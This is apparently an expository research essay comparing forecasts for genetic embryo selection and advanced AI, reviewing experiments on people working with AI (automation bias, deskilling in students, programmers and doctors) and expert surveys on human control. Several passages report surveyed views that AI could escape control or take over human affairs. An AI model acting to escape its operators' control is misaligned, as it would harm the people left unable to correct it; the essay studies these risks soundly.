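The forecast for 100 babies later slipped to September 2029. Reaching it requires only that some parents choose by the score, whether or not the score works. It may be hard to tell when the milestone has been reached, because couples who see predictions for health, height and intelligence can base their choice on a mixture of them.

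The predictions for Singapore and China are about which will be first, and they have almost no deadline. Forecasting on the Singapore question closes in 2040, but Metaculus has scheduled its resolution for 2300, so a 25% chance for Singapore is not evidence that it will happen soon. The best guide to timing is the forecast of December 2049 for widespread selection, though only 37 people contributed to it. IVF accounts for a few per cent of births in most rich countries, so for a tenth of newborns to be selected, many couples who could conceive without IVF would usually have to choose it.

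Forecasters also gave a 55% chance that by 2100 at least one jurisdiction will require genetic engineering for all births. One small state would be enough, and the requirement might concern disease rather than intelligence. But if any jurisdiction imposes it, parents there will lose control over a decision that selection companies now advertise as a choice.

### How Beck's estimate breaks down

Beck got his 73% technical chance for the stem-cell route by multiplying three 90% chances: that a score would explain 20% of the variance in IQ, that human embryos could be made from stem-cell eggs, and that the process would yield 45 embryos at a time. For the ten-embryo route, he got 72% by multiplying an 80% chance of a score that explains 35% of the variance by a 90% chance of having ten embryos. His third route needed a score that explains 50%, and he gave it only a 40% chance. Scores for height,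 which is much easier to measure than intelligence, had levelled off at about 40% of the variance.

The first of Beck's 90% estimates now looks close to settled, because one company reports a score that explains 19% of the variance, although that figure includes a correction for unreliable tests that Beck did not apply to his. Raising the estimate to 100% would increase the technical chance from 73% to 81% and his overall forecast from 49% to about 54%, close to the Metaculus crowd's.

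Beck's agreement with the Metaculus crowd is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two forecasts are not fully independent. Beck took his 90% probability for stem-cell eggs from another Metaculus forecast.

### The Uncertain Future

The Singularity Institute, an American organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already built a tool for combining estimates in this way. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a website that used each user's beliefs to calculate when AI might reach human level. Users gave separate probability distributions for questions such as how long computer chips would keep improving, how much computing power a model of the brain would need, and whether a nuclear war would interrupt progress.

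In the model, enhancement could speed up science, including AI research. Drugs that made scientists much more productive would also bring forward the AI those scientists were building, so enhancement and AI would not simply be in a race.

For one question, users estimated how much drugs, implants, brain-computer interfaces, augmented reality and similar methods would multiply the world's scientific progress. The site offered several ready-made answers, with arguments for each. In the table, a multiplier of 2 means that science would progress twice as fast.

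| Argument | Median multiplier by 2070 | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution has already optimised the brain, so changes will be hard to make and have side effects | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Better software and organisation will help researchers without changing their brains | 4.5 | 2 to 10 |
| Drugs and other biological methods will work well, and scientists already want them | 7 | 1.0 to 49 |

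The argument for the largest multiplier cited a poll in which 20% of scientists reported using performance-enhancing drugs for non-medical reasons. The poll shows demand for such drugs but doesn't measure how well they work. For drugs, the small gains in later trials support the first row. The prediction about software has held up better, since AI tools now do parts of a researcher's job.

The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledged that the model treated a user's uncertainties as independent when they were not. For example, someone who learned that a brain model must copy every neuron would raise their estimates of both the computing power and the scanning technology required. The page also warned that people's guesses shift toward any number they have just seen, a risk that the ready-made answers must have increased.

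It also repeated a 2008 forecast by the Hinxton Group, a panel of independent experts, that researchers would derive sperm and eggs from stem cells between 2013 and 2018. Researchers did not complete the full process even in mice until 2021, and clinics still cannot offer it to patients. This is a reason to be cautious about Beck's 90%, because the route most likely to produce large genetic gains depends on a technology that experts have already predicted too early.

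### Current dates for AI

Forecasts of advanced AI now range from 2028 to 2098.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers | April 2028 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, April to May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
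| Experts, April to May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

The earliest date comes from Metaculus' *In what year will there will be High Level Machine Intelligence*. The researchers' dates come from AI Impacts' latest survey, published in September 2026. The median forecast for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years.

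The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a more detailed definition. The AI must be on sale, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

The panel's median dates are conditional on this happening before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050. Together, these give only about a 40% overall chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the 50% level, at 2050, and the 75% level, at 2065, so the experts' overall median is closer to 2057.

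### Why the dates disagree

Wording has a large effect even within one survey. The same group of researchers expected the automation of every occupation 56 years later than machines that can do every task. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, and Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers cannot fully explain the gap. It was even wider in the 2023 round, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Respondents may picture software passing a test when they read "tasks" and a world without human nurses or judges when they read "occupations". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to both wordings and reporting a range, which for an earlier round ran from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

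Different definitions cannot explain the gap between the Metaculus forecast and the expert panel's. The Metaculus milestone is in most respects harder, because AI must do every cognitive task more cheaply than people, yet its date is about 20 years earlier. The forecasters themselves disagree, and Sarma and colleagues also find disagreement among people who work together and look at the same data.

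Under a looser definition, some researchers think AI has already reached the milestone. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such AI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

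The later dates deserve somewhat less weight. The AI Impacts answers are two years old, only 10% of those invited replied, and the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented. The expert panel has also expected too little progress on short-range questions that are easy to check. Its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from later results that this forecast substantially underestimated progress.

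The panel also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes in a test before the survey closed. Reaching eight hours, which the median expert did not expect until 2030, would take fewer than one and a half more doublings.

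AI may also be speeding up its own development. In November 2026 METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The same article quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. If he is right, children enhanced by any genetic method started today would still be infants or unborn when it happens.

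### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would copy a brain's structure into software closely enough to reproduce its thinking. An emulated person who thought faster than a living one would count as both an enhanced human and an AI, so enhanced people and more capable AI could in principle arrive at the same time.

Few experts have forecast a date for brain emulation. Bainbridge's median of 2085 was for a machine functionally equivalent to a brain, which need not be a copy of any particular person's. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computers capable of subjective experience. The experts thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of it in principle, but expected systems based on machine learning to have it first. Their median probability that a computer of any type would be capable of subjective experience by 2050 was 50%.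 These forecasts were about experience, not intelligence, but they give no reason to expect emulation before other advanced AI.

### A child selected in 2027

If a couple selects an embryo in 2027, the child could be born by early 2028, finish school in 2046 and begin a research degree in 2050, at age 22. A doctorate would take until about 2055, and most researchers do their best work after that. The next table compares this schedule with three AI dates. For genetic methods, it gives the year the first children could begin research, about 23 years after selection.

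| Method | When it could help researchers | By 2028 (Metaculus) | By 2042 (AI researchers) | By 2050 (expert panel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI assistants | Now | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing drugs | Now | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly |
| Enhancing implants, on GESDA's horizon | About 2050 | No | No | Barely |
| Embryo selection in 2027 | 2050 | No | No | Barely |
| Widespread selection in one country from the end of 2049 | About 2072 | No | No | No |
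| A 10-point genetic method first sold in 2050 | 2073 | No | No | No |

Repeated embryo selection and the editing of many genes have no well-founded dates, but the same delay would follow the first birth.

The table compares medians, so the actual order could still be the reverse. The expert panel's figures imply about a 60% chance that AI will not have met the panel's definition by 2050, so the first selected children would more likely than not begin their careers before AI met it. The chance that AI will still not have met it by 2065 is about 40%, so even on this cautious forecast, a generation beginning research in the 2070s would probably start after AI had met it.

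Even if enhanced people arrived before more capable AI, they would matter little if there were very few of them. Only about 0.13% of people have an IQ above 145. If selection added five points on average and left the spread unchanged, about 0.38% of selected children would score above 145, or fewer than one in a hundred. The share could be higher, because parents who pay for selection may themselves score well above average. If a country used selection for a tenth of its newborns, that generation would have about 18% more people above 145. This could be valuable over a century, but it would not greatly change the number of exceptional researchers available to work on AI before 2050.

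### If AI speeds up biology

Many people expect AI to accelerate science soon. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their own field. All the respondents had joined a ChatGPT plan for academics. The paper also warns that speeding up some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain slow.

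Enhancement has several such slow tasks. Suppose a method needs *R* years of research, *C* years of safety testing and *G* years for the people it affects to grow up. If AI makes the research *k* times faster, the total wait is

wait = *R*/*k* + *C* + *G*

An illustrative timeline for repeated embryo selection allows 15 years for research, five for testing and 23 for the children to grow up. If work started in 2026, the first researchers born this way would appear in 2069. Research five times faster would bring the date forward to 2057. Even instant research would bring it forward only to 2054, because testing and growing up would still take 28 years.

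Methods for adults avoid that delay. An enhancing implant that needed 17 years of research and seven years of trials would arrive in 2050, in line with GESDA's horizon. If the research went five times faster but the trials still took seven years, the implant would arrive around 2036, before the AI researchers' median forecast of 2042. AI that accelerated biology would therefore help implants and drugs far more than it would help genetic selection.

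But the AI dates would probably move earlier too. AI research happens largely on computers, while biologists must wait for cells to grow and for patients to show side effects. If AI halved the 16 years remaining until 2042, the AI milestone would fall in 2034 and the implant would again come after it.

The speed-up also depends on very capable AI. In the expert panel's most optimistic scenario for 2030, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, finds new cures for cancer on its own, and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP* gives the average expert's probability for this scenario as 23%, although one reader argues that this misreports the experts' answers. In this scenario, advanced AI would exist before its discoveries enhanced anyone. Enhanced people could come first only if AI became very good at biology while remaining well short of people at other work,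 or if developers held back general AI while medical research continued.

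## Experiments on people who think and work with AI

Software is the one strong form of cognitive enhancement that adults can already use, so researchers can test its effects directly. AI assistance usually improves people's performance while they have it. Their performance after losing it depends largely on how they used it. People who ask AI to explain things often keep some of the gain, while people who have it do the work often perform worse than those who never had it. Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, so they provide little evidence about how years of AI use affect judgement.

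### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

A person working with AI can do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI that did not generate text or images. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did better than either alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

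Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) then had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier set. *AutoAnalysis* reports results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person to about the 70th percentile. But the combinations did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone.

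That second figure is less certain because it is based on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Few experiments tested the AI alone, and those that did may be unusual. Results also varied widely between experiments. People and AI tended to do better together when they handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation.

### How a person can make an AI system less accurate

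Suppose an AI system answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and the woman checking its work would get 70% of any set of questions right on her own. If she accepts every answer, the score stays at 90. If she can't tell which answers are wrong but feels she ought to intervene, she might substitute her own answers to 20 questions, in effect at random. The AI gets 72 of the other 80 right and she gets 14 of her 20, so the score falls to 86.

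Some ability to spot errors helps, but it has to be fairly good. If her 20 questions include six of the AI's ten errors, the final score is 76 + 14 = 90, the same as if she had done nothing. If they include eight, it rises to 92. When she takes over a share *q* of the questions, the accuracy of the final answers changes by

change = *q* × (*h* − *a*)

where *h* is her accuracy on those questions and *a* is the AI's accuracy on the same ones.

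A better AI makes her task harder. Suppose it answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, and the 20 she takes over include both of its errors. The AI would have got 18 of those 20 right, but she gets only 14, so her intervention lowers the score from 98 to 94. To raise the score, she would have to intervene much less often or know much more about the questions she takes over.

People can also intervene too little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer. To measure this bias, researchers can deliberately include some wrong advice, then compare participants' error rate with that of people who received no advice. If 30% of doctors miss a growth on an unmarked image and 50% miss it after software labels the image clear, the wrong advice has added 20 percentage points to the error rate. Without the comparison group, researchers would also blame the software for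 mistakes that doctors would have made anyway.

Automation bias reduces people's control over their own decisions by leading them to act on false beliefs. It also weakens their control over AI systems, because requiring a person to approve every AI decision provides little protection if that person can't recognise a bad one.

### Practising with AI and then working without it

Researchers study cognitive offloading by recording how much of a task people hand over and then testing how well they manage alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of this kind. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students practised with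 an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, others used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a third group had no AI.

According to the study's abstract, reproduced in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the ordinary chatbot improved students' performance during practice by 48%, and the version with hints improved it by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had access. The hints prevented at least part of this loss.

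*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in adults after only about ten minutes. The researchers recruited 1,222 people for three randomised trials. Some participants worked on fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions, which they could answer or skip.

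| Trial | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerated the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those in the AI group who had copied the AI's answers. In the second trial, they based exclusions on a test given beforehand, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

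In that second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation could explain part of the gap, although the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may have skipped questions out of annoyance at losing a convenient tool. The control group had also just solved a series of similar problems unaided, so part of the gap is skill that the AI group failed to gain rather than skill it lost.

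Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured offloading more precisely. They asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order using a set of clues. Participants first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes on puzzles where most of them could request help, and finally worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and lowered their score by a fraction of a point.

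The researchers calculated each person's "solo share", the fraction of their time on a puzzle before they first asked for help. Someone who asked after 60 seconds and finished 40 seconds later had a solo share of 60%. People with higher solo shares improved more. The number of requests made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for solo share and initial ability.

In the final phase, people who had been offered cheap help were as accurate as those offered none, but they took about 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. People also tended to do better with AI than they would without it, so a teacher or employer who sees only assisted work could overestimate their unassisted ability.

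### Learning to program with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial for the AI company Anthropic with 52 software developers, described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a programming library that was new to them. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. All the developers then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

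The developers with AI assistance were not significantly faster, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was widest for debugging. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. This matters for human control of AI systems because people who supervise AI-written code need to be able to find its mistakes.

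Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted the assisted group by how they used the assistant. Four had it write all the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it, and they scored 86%. These groups are too small to show which approach is best. But an employer who saw only the finished code would have had trouble telling the two who understood it from the four who delegated everything.

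### Trials that found lasting gains

Some trials found that access to AI improved people's performance even after they lost that access. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly assigned the students to sessions that either allowed or banned AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students in the sessions that banned AI averaged 56.3%, and those in the sessions that allowed it scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher. Rule-breaking during this test may account for about a fifth of the gain.

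A week later, again without AI, the advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. This result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). No student broke the rules in the second session.

The benefits again depended on how people used the AI. Students who mostly asked for explanations still scored 0.24 standard deviations above the control group on the later test, though this estimate too was uncertain. A few students mainly had the AI write for them. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were no better than the other students'.

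Contractor and Reyes combined the results of 14 other studies and also found a positive average effect, a learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations. But many of those studies tested specially designed tutors, so the average may not apply to students using an ordinary chatbot.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial with about 100 law students. Students who used AI to draw together a set of legal sources improved that work by 50 to 70%, and they also did better when they then applied the law to a client's problem without AI. The researchers said in a reply on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) that they had predicted the opposite. They concluded that AI had helped the students understand the sources. The second task built on the first, so the trial doesn't show that these students would reason better about a different case.

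When all the students then used AI to revise their memos, many of the weaker drafts improved but some of the stronger ones got worse. Some students may have accepted the AI's changes when they would have done better to trust their own work.

How much people learn from AI can depend on their experience. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 trial by the economist David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may find it easier to recognise what is good in a draft and reuse it. If so, beginners would learn less from AI than experienced people do, even though beginners have more to learn.

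### AI tutors in schools and universities

AI tutors can teach well under close supervision. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) describes a trial with 165 British pupils in which human tutors checked an AI system's messages before sending them. Pupils taught by the supervised AI later solved 66.2% of problems on new topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils taught by human tutors alone. The human tutors approved about three-quarters of the AI's messages with few or no edits. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school.

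Results have been weaker in larger trials. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some students used Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach without giving answers, during extra mathematics lessons. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about what students gain from the same company's exercises without AI. The median student sent the tutor a message on only a third of the days they practised, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

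*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 American undergraduates. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the course's online system by 0.90. Across all the courses, the effect on grades was smaller and less certain. Students may have replaced useful study with the tutor, and a trial that compares only minutes of tutoring would miss this.

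### Doctors who lose their AI assistance

The students and developers in these trials were learning something new. Skilled workers could also lose abilities they already have. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software highlights possible growths on the screen.

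*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI.

The decline is large enough to be worrying, but the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so it cannot establish that AI caused the decline. The patients may have differed between the two periods, for example, or detection may have fallen for some seasonal reason.

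A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It was 36.3% afterwards, but this was not significantly higher than the original rate once the researchers accounted for which doctors did the procedures.

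The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study, because it measured a different outcome, it was not randomised either, and some of the less experienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase. But its estimate for experienced doctors makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. Their odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times their odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), although this estimate does not adjust for differences between patients. The Polish estimate for adenomas, which adjusts for other factors, was 0.69, but it also has a wide margin of error.

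Even if doctors' unaided skill does decline, patients could still benefit as long as the software is available. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where AI increased adenoma detection by doctors of all skill levels. Losing unaided skill would matter most when the software failed or missed a growth.

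### Which results depend on the AI model

Findings about how much AI improves people's work go out of date quickly. Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which a reasoning model from OpenAI and a tool that searched legal sources each improved the quality of law students' work. Earlier research with GPT-4 had not found such an improvement. Anthropic's trial, which found no speed-up, is probably also out of date. The developers in it typed questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, whereas current AI agents can write, run and correct whole programs.

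The shortfall in human-AI combinations will also change. Vaccaro and colleagues include only peer-reviewed experiments, so their average reflects models older than the current ones. As AI improves, people using it should outperform unaided people by more. But people will be able to improve the AI's answer on fewer tasks, and the shortfall could grow if they keep intervening as often as they do now.

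The learning losses are more likely to persist, because they don't depend on the AI making mistakes. Wu and colleagues used simulated help that was always right, and Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the solutions to the fraction problems. People also have more reason to delegate to a more capable AI. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning even more, because users no longer have to think about how to phrase each question.

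Changes in automation bias are harder to predict. Better AI gives fewer wrong answers, so people have fewer chances to accept one. But people who rarely see an error get little practice at noticing one, and the remaining errors may be those people are least able to check. A good test would need to include rare, realistic mistakes, since people who expect an error on every tenth question will be unusually alert.

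### What short trials cannot show about judgement

The longest studies of students are observational. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes a 30-month study of secondary school students in central China. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their scores on monthly exams without AI had dropped by 20%. Losses on entrance exams reached their full size, between 18% and 24%, after about two years.

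The researchers compared students who had started using AI with those who had not yet started. This comparison works only if both groups would have progressed at the same rate without AI, but students who were about to lose interest in school may have taken up AI sooner. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students did just as well in exams, which fits the experimental evidence on offloading.

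Randomised trials deal better with such differences between people, but most have been far too short to detect a two-year effect. The Khanmigo trial lasted two years, but its tutor was set up not to give answers, so the trial did not test what happens when students have AI do their work. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI and could not say whether the loss would last until the next day. A week is long enough to show that students remember some facts about gene editing, but not whether they could judge a misleading claim about it five years later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a wider gap in the evidence. Controlled studies can measure whether people are forming new skills, but only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but mostly record them using skills they already have.

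Judgement is especially hard to test because it includes deciding which problem to work on, when to distrust an expert and how much risk to accept. People develop it partly by living with the results of their own decisions. A doctor who trained before AI and became careless might regain their skill after a few weeks of unaided work, but a doctor who trained with AI from the start might have no earlier skill to regain. AI might also let trainees work through many more cases and develop good judgement sooner. Trials that last an hour or a week are too short to distinguish between these possibilities.

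## Surveys on whether people will keep control

Much of the evidence on how much control people will have after decades of using AI is people's expectations. In broad canvassings, experts tend to expect AI to weaken people's control over their own decisions. AI researchers, asked about a much worse outcome, gave a median estimate of a 10% chance that people's inability to control AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. These findings are compatible, because someone can expect people to rely too much on AI advice without expecting AI to escape its operators' control.

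### The AAAI panel's doubts

In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. He asked them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming" (Michie, quoted in Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

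In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. They conferred by e-mail and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

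*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup that examined these ideas suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It also saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise surprises. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

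Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities or vote count, so "overall" could mean that nearly everyone agreed or that a sizeable minority didn't. The members also debated openly with well-known colleagues, which can create the social pressure that the Delphi method tries to reduce. Scientists in the field found its pace "somewhat disappointing" at the time, so the members' doubts may have rested partly on slow progress that has since sped up.

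Another subgroup took everyday control more seriously. It wanted AI systems that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and smoothly hand tasks back to people. It also warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to study people and organisations over long periods and then secretly act against them.

### Who will make the decisions in 2035

The Pew Research Center and Elon University began canvassing experts about digital life in the early 2000s. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026) lists dozens of their reports, including one from 2010 on whether the internet would enhance human intelligence and one from December 2018 called *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*.

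In the 2018 canvassing, 979 experts chose between two views of 2030. 
Sixty-three percent chose the view that AI would enhance people's capacities and leave most of them better off, while 37% chose the view that it would reduce people's autonomy so much that most would not be better off. But the question combined control with welfare, so neither answer suited someone who expected people to become both richer and less independent.

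Anderson and Rainie (2023), in *The Future of Human Agency*, asked experts whether the designers of AI systems in 2035 would let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of the 540 experts who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

Many of those who said no argued that the companies and governments behind the systems have little incentive to give users control. Christopher Savage, an expert on regulation, thought AI could in theory help people make rational decisions in their own interest, but suspected that most of the systems people get would come from organisations that want to steer them. Others blamed people's preference for convenience. Paul Jones, an information scientist, pointed out that people can override a search engine's default settings but mostly don't. Some experts thought the systems would be too complex and opaque for users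 to adjust.

Those who said yes often expected regulation, better design and digital literacy to catch up with the technology, as they believed had happened before. They also thought companies would protect users' control to stay competitive and keep the public's trust. Jeremy Foote, who studies online communities, found it hard to imagine people giving up their agency and expected them to find new kinds of decisions to make. Many who said yes expected people to have more control in some settings and less in others. Many who said no could have accepted that view too, so the 56% to 44% split probably exaggerates the disagreement.

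The word "easily" also mattered. Someone who can stop a recurring payment only after searching through several menus controls the decision, but not easily. An expert who expected most systems to work like this should have answered no, even though people would keep the final say.

The experts' point about people's preference for convenience concerned control over their own decisions, while the point about technology companies' power concerned control over institutions. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought that the question in 2035, as in 2022, would be "which humans are in control" and whether anyone would hold them accountable. Elon University's *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report* quotes Marcus Foth, who thought it would be good to replace the present decision-makers, given the problems facing humanity and the planet.

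The experts replied in summer 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, but many assumed that such systems would be part of daily life within a decade. The published report includes an answer generated by ChatGPT, which predicted that AI systems would give people control.

### Expected changes in human abilities

Elon continued the series without Pew after 2023. In the winter of 2024–25 its Imagining the Digital Future Center asked more than 300 experts how AI would change 12 human traits by 2035. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* reports that the experts expected mostly negative change in nine traits and mostly positive change in three. In July 2025 the center asked 1,005 American adults about the same traits. The table compares the experts' overall view with the public's answers, from Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings*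 (2025).

| Trait | Experts' overall view | Public: more negative | Public: more positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agency | Negative | 49% | 11% |
| Willingness to think deeply about complex ideas | Negative | 53% | 14% |
| Ability to think about one's own thinking | Negative | 53% | 10% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | Negative | 43% | 17% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | Positive | 48% | 16% |
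| Innovative thinking and creativity | Positive | 45% | 17% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | Positive | 38% | 24% |

The poll defined individual agency as "the ability to act independently in the world". Another 23% of the public expected equal amounts of positive and negative change in agency, 6% expected little or no change, and 12% didn't know.

The experts expected people to become better at making decisions but to have less agency. Both could happen together. A man who always follows an excellent AI financial adviser may invest better than before while acting less independently. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, he has not necessarily lost any control over his own decisions. The agency question is about independence, so it measures something slightly different from control.

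In another poll, more people feared becoming unable to think for themselves (about 56%) than feared a rogue AI destroying civilisation (27%). The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes the poll, an online survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that YouGov ran for Anthropic in late 2025.

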